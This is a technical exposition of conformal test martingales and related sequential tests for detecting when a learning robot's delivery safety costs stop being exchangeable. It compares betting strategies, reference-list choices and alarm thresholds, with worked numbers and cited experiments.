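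Suppose 30% of p-values are now at or below 0.1, and the p-values are spread evenly on each side of 0.1. The best payoffs are then 0.3/0.1 = 3 for a small p-value and 0.7/0.9 = 7/9 otherwise, and wealth typically grows by about 17% per delivery. With the earlier payoffs of 4 and 2/3, it typically grows by about 14%, so a moderately wrong guess slows growth only slightly.

She can also estimate the density from the p-values so far, as Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues proposed in *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (2012). Earlier work had used power bets, κp^(κ−1) with κ between 0 and 1, which pay a lot when a p-value is tiny, but the resulting martingale grows only if there are many tiny p-values. With a plug-in martingale, she bets on any region where p-values have been common, and hardly bets at all if they have been spread evenly.

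Vovk describes a version that needs only a histogram. The gambler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 10 bins and puts 10 dummy p-values in each to steady the early estimates. Suppose 15 of the first 50 real p-values land in the lowest bin, where we would expect five. The payoff for another p-value in that bin is (10 + 15)/(10 + 5) = 1.67. For a bin with three real p-values, it is 13/15 = 0.87.

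On the 740 absence records from the Brazilian courier company, this bet ended with a wealth of about 100, compared with 0.008 when Vovk shuffled the records. But neither this bet nor the variants he tried produced evidence of a change before about the 650th record.

Fedorova and colleagues prove that, in the long run, a plug-in martingale grows at least as fast as a martingale that uses any fixed positive, continuous betting function. The proof assumes that the p-values settle into a stable distribution and that the estimate converges to it. If a robot keeps learning, its p-values may never settle, and an operator wants to know about a change much sooner than a long-run guarantee applies.

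The flexible bet doesn't always perform best in practice. On 9,298 scanned digits in their original order, Fedorova and colleagues' plug-in martingale reached 3.9 × 10⁸, while an average over power bets reached 2.0 × 10¹⁰. On a set of satellite data, however, the power bets were inadequate and the plug-in method was needed.

The Simple Jumper was faster than the plug-in method in a simulation by MAPIE, a Python library for conformal prediction. MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* runs both methods on the same stream with an alarm threshold of 20. After an abrupt change, the Jumper raised the alarm within 66 observations and the plug-in method within 173. After a subtler change, the delays were 192 and 409 observations. These are single runs, but another of the library's examples, where every p-value is 0.02 at first, shows why the plug-in method is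 slower. It has to collect p-values before it can learn from them, so it needed 123 observations while the Jumper needed 11.

After 1,680 exchangeable observations, the plug-in method's capital was 0.298, while the Jumper's was 0.000132.

### Bets on spread and shape

Some changes leave the average p-value near 0.5. For example, the robot that drives faster but sometimes gets stuck in a crowd may have more very low and very high costs, so its p-values gather near 0 and 1. Linear bets can't profit from this. If two deliveries have p-values of 0.05 and 0.95, the bet with ε = −1 multiplies wealth by 1.45 and then by 0.55, leaving about 80% of it. The bet with ε = 1 gives the same result.

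Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, replaces the straight line with curves called shifted Legendre polynomials, each of which has an average of zero between 0 and 1. The polynomial of degree 1 gives the linear bet again. Degree 2 gives

f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1),

which for positive ε pays at both ends and loses in the middle. With ε = 1/2, p-values of 0.05 and 0.95 each multiply wealth by about 1.36. Degree 3 bets on lopsidedness, and higher degrees on more complicated shapes. Each polynomial can take the place of the line in the Simple Jumper, here with five accounts (ε = −1/2, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/2).

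A single jumper that combines four degrees, with five stakes for each, needs 5⁴ = 625 accounts, so when conditions change, the best account receives only 1/625 of the redistributed money. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the "jumping tax". His remedy, the Variational Legendre Jumper, runs a separate five-account jumper for each degree. It averages the stakes within each jumper, weighted by the money in the accounts, and places one bet that combines these averages. The bet is still fair because the averages depend only on earlier p-values.

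He tested the method on chemical measurements and quality scores for 4,898 white wines and 1,599 red ones. The table shows the final wealth after 4,898 wines as a power of ten, so −8.4 means 10^(−8.4).

| Order of the wines | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degrees 1 and 2, variational | Degrees 1 to 3, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | −8.4 | −6.1 | −4.4 | −14.6 | −19.1 |
| Red, then white | 39.4 | 10.4 | 1.1 | 49.8 | 49.3 |
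| White, then red | 32.4 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Original order | 56.2 | 15.8 | 19.9 | 72.0 | 88.9 |

The combined bets grow most when the wines change but also lose most when the order is random. The degree 2 and 3 bets alone do worse than the linear bet because the main change is in the average p-value.

The enormous final values are a poor guide to how soon an alarm would come. In a second experiment, which started with white wines and switched to red, the linear jumper took a median of 86 red wines to reach a wealth of 100, and the jumper with degrees 1 and 2 took 83. At a threshold of one million, the gap widened, with medians of 165 and 141. For an operator with an ordinary threshold, the main reason to add degree 2 is to catch changes in spread that a linear bet would miss altogether.

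Hallberg Szabadváry recommends averaging five jumpers with jumping rates from 0.0001 to 1 when nobody knows how fast conditions will change. At a rate of 1, the accounts are equal before every bet, so their gains and losses cancel and that jumper's wealth stays at 1. The average of the five can then never fall below 0.2, which limits how much wealth the gambler loses before a late change.

### Other sequential tests of exchangeability

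All the bets so far are designed to detect p-values that are unevenly distributed. Dependence between episodes can leave the distribution even and show up only in the order of the p-values. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman (2021), in *Conformal testing*, simulated sequences of 0s and 1s in which each value tended to repeat the one before it. The Simple Jumper did poorly, even when the probability of a repeat was 90%.

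A conformal martingale can still detect this pattern if it uses the previous p-value. In one simplified bet, a p-value of at most 0.5 is a sign that the last observation was a 1. The gambler then multiplies her wealth by 1.8 if the next p-value is also at most 0.5, and by 0.2 otherwise. After a p-value above 0.5, she swaps the two multipliers. Her wealth grew quickly, but the bet's designers already knew the repeat probability.

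Other methods avoid conformal p-values. For binary data, Ramdas and colleagues built an e-process, which is like playing many games in parallel, one against each possible rate of 1s. The evidence is no larger than the gambler's wealth in the least successful game, so it can become large only if every constant rate looks implausible. It is calculated by dividing the observed sequence's average probability under models in which each value depends on the last by its highest probability under any constant rate. For ten deliveries below a limit followed by ten above it, this ratio is about 900.

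An e-process can use the full data, and the operator may stop it at any time, based on anything in the data. But this e-process works only for data that are binary or take a few possible values. To use it, she would have to replace each cost with a record of whether it exceeded a fixed limit.

Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, take observations two at a time instead. The gambler sees both values but not their order, and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability, each order has probability 1/2. If she assigns 60% to one order and 40% to the other, her wealth is multiplied by 1.2 if the first is correct and by 0.8 if the second is. She can use all earlier data to choose her bet, but she may stop only after a complete pair.

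Saha and Ramdas prove that a gambler's wealth under pairwise betting grows exponentially when each observation depends on the previous one in certain standard ways. In their simulations with binary data, pairwise betting beat the Simple Jumper in three of four settings, though the e-process did even better. The method also works for continuous data, and it gave strong evidence against exchangeability in hourly records of six air pollutants in Beijing.

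Betting on the order within each pair would be a poor way to detect a single policy update, however. If deliveries are independent and the update happens between two pairs, both members of every pair come from the same policy, so either order remains equally likely and the gambler has no advantage. Slow drift gives her only a tiny one. If average cost rises by 0.01 standard deviations per delivery, the second cost in a pair is higher about 50.3% of the time. Conformal p-values are more useful here because they compare new deliveries with much older ones.

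Saha and Ramdas also objected that nobody had proved conformal tests would detect any class of departures from exchangeability. Later theoretical work has begun to address this gap. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) analyses existing conformal change detectors, proves them suboptimal and proposes a new construction.

### Choosing the score

The operator can rank deliveries by any score, meaning any number calculated from each episode, not just by raw cost. If the episodes are exchangeable and she applies the same fixed formula to each, the scores are also exchangeable, and the p-values remain independent and uniform. A poorly chosen score can make the test miss real changes, but it doesn't produce extra false alarms.

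The choice of score makes a large difference to how quickly the martingale detects a change. Vovk, Petej and their co-authors trained several models to predict the quality of white wines, then switched to red wines and ran the Simple Jumper until wealth reached 100. With a random forest, the median delay was 70 wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the absolute error. With support vector regression, the delays were 156 and 720. The fastest score was the distance from each wine to the most similar one in the training data. It had a median delay of 29, although it did not use the quality ratings.

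For the robot, the main alternative to raw cost is a residual, which is the cost minus what a model predicted for that delivery. Suppose one delivery in five falls on a market day. Market-day costs average 10 seconds and other costs average 4, each with a standard deviation of 2. The standard deviation of all raw costs is then about 3.1. An update that adds 2 seconds to every delivery shifts the raw costs by 0.64 standard deviations and the residuals by 1, so it is easier to detect in the residuals.

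Now suppose the update instead sends the robot through the market every day. Its average cost rises from 5.2 seconds to 10, and many deliveries exceed the bound. A model that expects 10 seconds in the market is still right, so the residuals don't change and a test that uses them can't detect the update. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) proves the general result that, for independent observations, no conformal test martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of its score the same. An operator who wants to protect a bound on raw cost should therefore monitor raw cost, with residuals as an addition.

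In theory the best score is the likelihood ratio between the new distribution of episodes and the old one. The operator can't calculate this without knowing the new distribution, but sometimes she doesn't need to, because the p-values depend only on how the scores rank the episodes. Ranking by cost gives the same order as ranking by the likelihood ratio of the costs if that ratio rises steadily with cost, as it does when a normal distribution shifts upwards without changing its spread.

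Residuals carry another risk if the prediction model also keeps learning. Its errors may shrink as it improves, so the residuals can stop being exchangeable even though the costs behave as before. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) raises this concern about systems that produce the scores used to monitor them. The operator can avoid this problem by freezing the prediction model before calibration. Alternatively, she can retrain it after each delivery, provided that the training ignores episode order and she rescores all episodes, old and new, with the new model before calculating the next p-value.

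## What new episodes are compared with

Delivery 29 in the worked table had a p-value of 0.15 because the list already held other slow deliveries made after the update. If its time of 11.7 seconds had been ranked among the 19 calibration deliveries alone, the p-value would have been between 0.05 and 0.10.

The standard test adds every new episode to the reference pool, so costs from a changed policy soon become part of what counts as normal. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*.

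### How new costs start to look normal

Take n deliveries with the old cost distribution, followed by a single change of policy. When the operator ranks the t-th delivery after the change, the list holds n old costs and t new ones, counting the delivery itself. Among the new costs it is equally likely to take any place, so that part of the comparison is uninformative. Only the old costs can show that anything has changed. If costs have risen, the average p-value is

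0.5 − m × n/(n + t),

where m is how far below 0.5 the average would be if the operator compared the delivery with old costs only. By the time the robot has made as many deliveries under the new policy as under the old one, half of the signal has gone.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* splits the p-value in the same way. It shows that, apart from the error in estimating the old distribution, contamination moves the p-value by at most t/(n + t), where n is the number of deliveries before the change and t is the number since. For the tenth delivery after 500 unchanged ones, the bound is only about 0.02, so contamination matters most when the change comes early.

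Shaer and colleagues simulated an early change by drawing 100 reference values and 300 monitored values from a standard normal distribution, then 2,000 values with a mean one standard deviation higher. By the formula above, the average p-value should drop to 0.24 at the change and climb back to 0.46 by the end. The running averages of their p-values followed this pattern, while p-values computed from the 100 reference values alone stayed extreme after the change.

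Freezing the score does not remove the problem. In *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) scored each observation against a fixed training set, mainly to save computation, but still ranked the scores among all those seen in the stream. They note that such a test cannot detect a change that comes before the stream's first observation. This is why the robot's list has to start with the calibration costs.

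### How much evidence a change can leave

A fading signal limits the total evidence. For small shifts, a rough, unpublished approximation gives the size of this limit. It assumes that costs are normally distributed, that the new policy raises them by d standard deviations, and that the gambler knows this and always places the best linear bet.

1. For small d, m is about d/(2√π), or 0.28d.
2. A linear bet with a stake of size ε adds about εm − ε²/24 to log wealth per delivery, because uniform p-values have a variance of 1/12. The best stake is 12m, which gives 6m², or about 0.48d².
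3. Contamination multiplies m by n/(n + t), so it multiplies the gain by the square of that fraction. Added up over all later deliveries, these squares come to about n.

Log wealth therefore grows by about 0.48 × d² × n in total, no matter how long the robot runs. Half of this growth comes in the first n deliveries after the change, and 90% comes in the first 9n.

With n = 100 and d = 0.25, the cap is 2.98. An alarm at α = 0.05 requires a log wealth of ln 20, which is just under 3.00, so the gambler's average log wealth never reaches the threshold, however long she waits. Yet the shift is large enough to matter, since it lowers the coverage of a 90% bound to 85%. Because log wealth fluctuates, the same approximation gives her about a 64% chance of reaching the threshold at some point. A gambler who had to learn the direction and size of the shift would do worse. Replacing the straight line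 with the ideal betting function would raise the constant only from 0.48 to 0.5.

For the operator with 19 calibration deliveries, the cap is only 2.3 if an update right after calibration raises costs by half a standard deviation. To raise the cap to ln 20 (about 3.0), she needs about 6.3/d² unchanged deliveries, where d is the shift in standard deviations. That is 25 deliveries for a shift of 0.5, 100 for 0.25 and 630 for 0.1. Monitored deliveries from before the change count towards this number.

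Contamination does less damage when the policy keeps drifting. If average cost rises by the same small amount with every delivery, each new delivery has a higher average cost than even the earlier ones made since the drift began. A similar calculation shows that contamination then removes at most half of the signal, and that the signal keeps growing.

### Why the operator cannot simply freeze the list

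The obvious remedy is to rank each new delivery among the calibration deliveries only. Each p-value is still uniform on its own, but the p-values are no longer independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that they are positively dependent. If the calibration deliveries happened to be unusually cheap, all later deliveries will tend to look expensive, and a gambler can learn this from the first few p-values and profit.

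Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated that any two such p-values have a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). This is only about 1% for n = 100, but it applies to every pair, so the effect adds up. They also calculated the effect on Fisher's combination test, a standard method that sums the logarithms of many p-values. With three test points for every calibration point, a test designed for a 5% error rate has a rate of 20.5% in large samples. The rate approaches 50% as the ratio of test points to calibration points grows, because the result then depends only on which calibration sample was drawn, and half of all calibration samples make later observations look unusual.

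These rates are averages over calibration samples, and an operator with an unlucky sample has a much higher false-alarm rate. By Bates and colleagues' formula, about one operator in six has a false-alarm probability above 53% when there are three test points per calibration point.

Collecting more test points does not make the distribution of their p-values converge to uniform, because the random error in the calibration sample never averages out. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) illustrates this with 100 calibration points.

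A gambler can profit steadily from this error. In a typical calibration sample of n deliveries, it moves the average p-value by about 1/√(12n), or 0.029 for n = 100. If she bets in the right direction with the best stake, her log wealth grows by about 1/(2n) per delivery, and her wealth reaches 20 after roughly 6n deliveries even though nothing has changed. With 19 calibration deliveries, that takes fewer than 120. Shaer and colleagues simulated a martingale that used a frozen reference set, and its false-alarm rate exceeded the intended 5% even when the set was large.

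### Taxing each bet

The conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues keeps the frozen list but reduces every payoff enough to cancel any profit from calibration error.

For any cost x, the operator can estimate the share of old-policy deliveries that cost at least x from the calibration sample. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of this estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

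w = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true share for every x at once. With δ = 0.1, the band width w is 0.122 for 100 calibration deliveries and 0.039 for 1,000.

The gambler chooses a stake ε between −1 and 1, and her wealth is multiplied by

1 + κ(ε(p − 0.5) − |ε|w),

where p is the share of calibration costs at least as high as the new one. The constant κ = 1/(0.5 + w) keeps the payoff between 0 and 2. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, compare the last term to a tax, because the gambler pays it whatever the outcome.

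The tax makes the game safe whenever the true shares lie within the band. If nothing has changed, the average p-value is then within w of 0.5, so a stake of ε gains at most |ε|w on average from the first term. The tax takes away at least that much, so her wealth is not expected to grow and Ville's inequality applies.

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the operator has a calibration sample for which the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Nothing limits the false alarms for the remaining samples. Liu and colleagues give the overall bound as

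α + (1 − α)δ,

which is 14.5% for α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the values in Shaer and colleagues' synthetic experiments. An operator who wanted 5% overall could choose δ = 0.025 and wait for a wealth of 39 instead of 20. With 100 calibration deliveries, this would raise the tax from 0.122 to 0.148.

Because new episodes are compared with a fixed list, the signal no longer fades, but it has to exceed the penalty. The figures below assume normally distributed costs and δ = 0.1, and are averaged over calibration samples.

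| Upward shift, in standard deviations | Coverage of a 90% bound | Fall in average p-value | Left after tax, n = 100 | Left after tax, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85% | 0.070 | nothing | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.138 | 0.016 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 61% | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.222 |

With 100 calibration deliveries, the gambler can expect a profit only if the shift exceeds about 0.44 standard deviations, at which point coverage has already fallen to 80%. With 1,000 deliveries, the limit is about 0.14 standard deviations, where coverage is 87%. With 19, it is 1.1 standard deviations, and coverage could fall to 57% before she can expect a profit.

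Shaer and colleagues prove that if the signal exceeds the tax, the test eventually raises an alarm with probability one. Their bound on the expected delay grows like 1/Δ², apart from a logarithmic factor, where Δ is the signal minus the tax. Halving Δ therefore at least quadruples the bound.

An algorithm called Online Newton Step adjusts the gambler's stake after each delivery, based on what would have made money. While nothing has changed, any stake loses money to the tax, so Shaer and colleagues set stakes below 0.1 to zero. Liu and colleagues show that the taxed bet is equivalent to splitting wealth between cash and two extreme bets, one on rising values and one on falling values. Their version needs no cut-off and repeatedly restarts the betting to cope with late changes.

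For n = 100, a typical calibration error moves the average p-value by 0.029, less than a quarter of the 0.122 tax. The tax is larger because the band has to hold at every cost level at once, whereas a linear bet is affected only by the average error. False alarms should therefore be far rarer than 14.5%, at least when no two costs are equal.

Ties can invalidate the guarantee against false alarms. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) ran the conditional test on fair coin flips coded as 0 and 1, with 1,000 calibration flips and no change, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs. With coin flips, ties raise the average share of calibration values at least as high as the new one from 0.5 to about 0.75, and the correction of 0.039 is far too small to offset this increase.

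Ties could easily occur among safety costs, because a robot may complete many deliveries without coming close to anyone. If a share s of deliveries have a cost of exactly zero and the other costs are all different, the average p-value is too high by s²/2. With 1,000 calibration deliveries and δ = 0.1, this error exceeds the tax when more than about 28% of deliveries have zero cost. The operator can prevent this by attaching a random number to every cost, including the calibration costs, and using these numbers to break ties.

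### Exact odds for the next rank

Kuang and Xia also freeze the list, but they calculate the dependence between ranks exactly instead of allowing for the worst case. The 19 calibration costs divide the range of possible costs into 20 gaps, and the first monitored delivery is equally likely to land in any of them. If it lands in the top gap, above 14.8 seconds, the old policy probably produces such costs often, so the second delivery is more likely to land there too.

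If nothing has changed, the probability that the t-th monitored delivery lands in a given gap is

(1 + N) / (n + t),

where N is the number of earlier monitored deliveries that landed in that gap. After a first delivery in the top gap, the probabilities for the second are 2/21 for the top gap and 1/21 for each of the others.

The proof uses a scale on which old-policy costs are uniform between 0 and 1. The calibration costs cut this interval into n + 1 pieces, and every way of cutting it is equally likely. If N of the monitored deliveries so far have landed in a piece, its expected length is (1 + N)/(n + t). *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes the same law as a Pólya urn, which starts with one ball of each of n + 1 colours. Whenever someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour.

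Two of the 20 gaps are above the robot's bound of 11.2 seconds. If four of the first ten monitored deliveries exceeded the bound, the probability that the eleventh will exceed it is (2 + 4)/30, or 20%, even if the policy has not changed. A gambler who naively used a frozen list would still treat exceeding the bound as a 10% event and would collect twice the fair payoff if it happened.

Before each delivery, the gambler in a predictive rank martingale assigns her own probabilities to the gaps. Her wealth is then multiplied by the probability she gave to the gap that occurs, divided by that gap's exact probability under the null hypothesis. Under the null, this factor has an expected value of 1 whatever probabilities she chooses, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, with no added δ. Like the cost bound, this guarantee holds on average over calibration samples. Kuang and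 Xia state it for i.i.d. data, but it also holds under exchangeability because the null probabilities depend only on the order of the costs. They break ties at random, and the false-alarm rate in the coin-flip experiment was 3.4%.

Kuang and Xia simplify the choice of probabilities by giving each position in the calibration list a score, which they call a feature. The gambler bets that the next score will be above or below the average that the exact law predicts. If u is the share of calibration costs below the new one, their two features are:

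- **Order**, u − 0.5, which is highest for the costliest deliveries and responds to a general rise or fall in costs.
- **Dispersion**, |2u − 1| − 0.5, which is high at both ends of the list and low in the middle. It responds when costs spread out or draw together.

The operator can choose any bounded feature before calibration, including one that records only whether a delivery exceeds the bound. She can also split her starting wealth equally between the two features. Her total wealth will then always be at least half of what it would have been with the better feature alone.

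The signal still fades under the exact law. Suppose a new policy raises the average order score from 0 to 0.26, as a shift of one standard deviation would. After ten such deliveries, the law predicts an average of 10 × 0.26/30, or 0.087, for the eleventh on the assumption that nothing has changed, so the gambler profits only from the remaining 0.173. Kuang and Xia prove that in general the signal shrinks as (n + 1)/(n + t), almost the same factor as in the standard test. The new costs are not added to the reference list, but they affect the prediction because it must allow for an unrepresentative calibration sample. The evidence cap of about 0.48 × d² × n therefore also applies to the order feature.

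### How the tests compare in experiments

Shaer and colleagues compared the conditional test with the standard one on synthetic data, using 1,000 reference values from a standard normal distribution. They did 100 runs each for immediate shifts, delayed shifts and gradual drift, and found that the conditional test detected the change faster in all three cases.

They also monitored an image classifier. The reference values measured the classifier's uncertainty on clean photographs, and the stream was 37,500 photographs with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or blur. The conditional test was faster than the standard test with 500 or 4,000 reference images, but not with 100. With 100, the conditional test raised no alarm in 9 of 150 runs, and the standard test raised none in 4.

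Kuang and Xia repeated the synthetic experiments with 1,000 runs each. The table shows how many observations, counted from the change or the start of the drift, each test needed to raise an alarm in 80% of runs.

| Change | Order feature | Order and dispersion portfolio | Conditional test | Standard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate shift of 1 standard deviation | 24 | 27 | 30 | 37 |
| Immediate shift of 1.5 | 15 | 17 | 17 | 24 |
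| Immediate shift of 2 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Shift of 2 after about 200 unchanged values | 27 | 27 | 34 | 38 |
| Drift of 0.015 per observation | 68 | 71 | 77 | 76 |
| Drift of 0.03 | 44 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Drift of 0.05 | 33 | 35 | 37 | 40 |

The limits on the stakes are a more likely cause of the standard test's delay here than contamination, which cannot explain most of it. With 1,000 reference values, contamination removes less than 4% of an immediate shift's signal over the first 37 observations. In the version that Kuang and Xia ran, the standard test could multiply its wealth by at most 1.25 per observation, so it needed at least 14 observations to reach a wealth of 20. The order feature could multiply its wealth by about 1.5 per observation. Measuring how much the choice of reference matters would require a comparison with equal limits.

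The differences were larger with few calibration points. Kuang and Xia applied the tests to another image classifier, with 20, 30 or 50 clean images for calibration and the most severe level of corruption. The order feature reached 80% detection after 28, 23 and 20 observations, and the standard test after 176, 61 and 40. The conditional test needed 94 observations with 50 calibration images and 3,757 with 30. With 20, it did not reach 80% detection within 5,000 observations, and its tax is about 0.30, which is larger than most signals.

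The order feature and the standard test lose signal at nearly the same rate, so the size of the bets probably matters here too. With cautious bets, the martingale takes longer to reach the threshold, and with a small sample the signal fades in the meantime.

Kuang and Xia also tested changes to a distribution's spread or shape that left its centre the same. The dispersion feature and the portfolio almost always detected these changes within 1,000 observations, while the order feature, the conditional test and the standard test almost never did. For a robot that makes most deliveries more quickly but sometimes gets stuck in a crowd, the portfolio looks like the safer choice.

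When nothing changed, none of the methods exceeded a 5% false-alarm rate in 10,000 runs of 20,000 normally distributed values, even the conditional test, whose guarantee allows a higher rate. None of these experiments used the costs of a learning policy. The small calibration samples are probably the closest match, because calibration episodes on a real robot are expensive, but severe image corruption may produce a much stronger signal than a policy update.

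### A ceiling for every distribution-free test

Kuang and Xia prove that the evidence is limited for any test whose false-alarm probability is at most α under every possible cost distribution.

With enough new deliveries, the operator can estimate the new cost distribution as precisely as she likes, but her only information about the old one comes from the n calibration costs. The test must also avoid false alarms when the robot had the new distribution from the start. That case differs from a real change only in the distribution of the calibration costs, so the probability of detecting the change cannot exceed the power of the best level-α test of whether those n costs came from the old distribution or the new one.

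For normally distributed costs and a shift of d standard deviations, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most

Φ(d√n − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 1.645 for α = 0.05. This gives the following ceilings:

| Calibration episodes | d = 0.1 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 11% | 29% | 70% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 26% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
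| 1,000 | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

For n = 100 and d = 0.25, the ceiling is 80%, compared with roughly 64% for the gambler who places the best linear bets. A better test could close some of that gap, but it could not exceed 80%, however long monitoring continued after the change. Deliveries before the change raise the ceiling because they are further samples from the old policy.

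The conditional test is consistent with this limit, even though it detects a strong enough shift with probability one. Its false-alarm guarantee is weaker because it holds only for most calibration samples, so the overall false-alarm level to put into the formula is 14.5%, not 5%. Detection is also certain only for calibration samples where the signal exceeds the tax, so the probability of detection averaged over all samples is below one.

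The exception for a share δ of calibration samples is unavoidable. Kuang and Xia prove that a test that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below α for every calibration sample and every distribution detects any change with probability at most α. The 19 robot costs could have come from almost any distribution, if it is given a tiny extra chance of producing exactly those values. If the test had to limit false alarms under all these distributions, the calibration costs could never count as evidence that the old policy was different.

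The conditional test's log wealth can grow without limit, while the exact method's is capped, but the rough calculation from earlier suggests that this advantage rarely affects whether an alarm comes at all. A shift can overcome the tax only if m is greater than w, and the cap of 6m²n is then more than 3 ln(2/δ). With δ = 0.1, this puts the cap above 9.0, which is three times the log wealth needed for an alarm at α = 0.05. On this approximation, the exact method has ample evidence to detect any small shift that the conditional test can detect, and it can also detect shifts that the tax would hide from the conditional test.

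## Setting the alarm threshold

So far the operator has raised an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α. This works well for a trial of a few weeks, but a robot that delivers parcels for years needs another rule, because a gambler who has lost money on thousands of ordinary deliveries has almost nothing left when costs rise.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The false-alarm probability is the chance that the alarm ever sounds if nothing changes. A threshold of 1/α keeps it at or below α, so the alarm sounds at a wealth of 20 for a 5% limit and 100 for a 1% limit. The average run length is the expected number of episodes before a false alarm if nothing changes. An operator who requires it to be at least γ = 10,000 episodes accepts that false alarms will happen, but wants them to be rare.

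If an alarm rule has a false-alarm probability below 1, its average run length (the average wait for a false alarm on an unchanged stream) is infinite. For example, a rule with a false-alarm probability of at most 5% never raises an alarm on at least 95% of unchanged streams. The wait on those streams is infinite, so the average is too. The operator therefore has to decide whether she can accept an occasional false alarm.

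Vovk notes that the guarantee from Ville's inequality is often criticised as too strong to be useful, because the gambler loses wealth in exchange for it while the observations remain exchangeable. Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper on a million exchangeable observations, and its median final wealth was 10^(−1720), a loss of about 0.4% per observation. At this rate, wealth is typically about 0.02 after 1,000 deliveries and has to grow about a thousandfold to reach 20. After 5,000 deliveries, it has to grow about eight billionfold.

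### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Two classical procedures avoid this problem by measuring how much wealth has grown since some earlier episode, not since the start. If S_n is the gambler's wealth after n episodes, the CUSUM statistic is the largest ratio of current to past wealth,

G_n = max(S_n/S_0, S_n/S_1, …, S_n/S_(n−1)),

and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is the sum of the same ratios,

R_n = S_n/S_0 + S_n/S_1 + … + S_n/S_(n−1).

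In both procedures, the operator raises an alarm when the statistic reaches γ. She can update each one from its previous value and the latest payoff, b_n = S_n/S_(n−1):

G_n = b_n × max(G_(n−1), 1) and R_n = b_n × (R_(n−1) + 1),

with both starting at 0. Under CUSUM, a gambler who has fallen below 1 gets a top-up to 1 before her next bet. Under Shiryaev–Roberts, she gets an extra 1 before every bet, however much she has. These formulas also avoid a numerical problem. When Vovk and colleagues computed the ratios directly, the Jumper's wealth became too small for the computer to represent after almost 200,000 observations.

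The next table shows the results of both procedures on the ten deliveries from earlier, using the linear bet with ε = −1. The update that raised costs came before delivery 24.

| Delivery | Payoff | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.20 |
| 22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| 23 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 2.92 |
| 24 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 5.53 |
| 25 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 9.40 |
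| 26 | 1.14 | 2.31 | 11.86 |
| 27 | 1.45 | 3.36 | 18.65 |
| 28 | 1.48 | 4.97 | 29.08 |
| 29 | 1.35 | 6.71 | 40.60 |

The gambler's ordinary wealth at delivery 29 was 3.77. CUSUM was higher because it leaves out the losses before the update. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic was higher still, but it also has to reach a threshold much higher than 20.

The extra money explains why the average run length is at least γ. Under Shiryaev–Roberts, the gambler receives 1 per delivery and places only fair bets, so if nothing changes, her expected total equals the expected number of deliveries. She holds at least γ when the alarm sounds, so the expected number of deliveries by then must be at least γ. CUSUM uses the largest ratio, which cannot exceed the sum that Shiryaev–Roberts uses, so CUSUM never raises its alarm earlier and its average run length is also at least γ.

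The guarantee is fairly tight for Shiryaev–Roberts. In 100,000 simulations of the Simple Jumper with γ set to one million, Vovk and colleagues found a mean of 1.125 million observations before a false alarm. The mean exceeds γ because the statistic usually overshoots the threshold. The waits varied widely, with a quarter shorter than 320,000 observations and half shorter than 781,000.

For CUSUM the guarantee is very loose. When Vovk and colleagues used a threshold of 400,000, only 820 of 100,000 simulated streams raised a false alarm within a million observations. If that rate holds, the average run length is about 120 million observations, or 300 times the threshold. An operator who prefers CUSUM should therefore find the threshold by simulation.

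Vovk and colleagues also consider a threshold that rises with time. If an alarm is raised when CUSUM reaches 4n at the n-th observation, the probability of a false alarm within a million observations is at most about 1%. Raising an alarm when wealth reaches 100 is more sensitive than this rule for roughly the first 900 observations, and a fixed CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is more sensitive after 100,000 observations. An operator could run all three rules together, with a total false-alarm probability of at most about 3%.

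### A fresh bet before every episode

CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts forgive the gambler's old losses, but if she adapts her strategy, they don't reset it. After many ordinary deliveries, the Simple Jumper usually keeps most of its money in the account that doesn't bet, so it reacts slowly when costs rise. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas start a completely new gambler before every episode instead. If M_(k,t) is what the gambler who started at episode k has made from a stake of 1 by episode t, they track the weighted sum

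w_1 M_(1,t) + w_2 M_(2,t) + … + w_t M_(t,t),

or alternatively its largest term. The weights w_k, fixed in advance, determine what kind of guarantee the operator gets.

When the weights sum to at most 1, the operator divides a single starting budget among all future gamblers and holds each share in reserve until that gambler starts betting. Together, the bets and the reserve are a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 or less, so the threshold of 1/α still limits the false-alarm probability to α.

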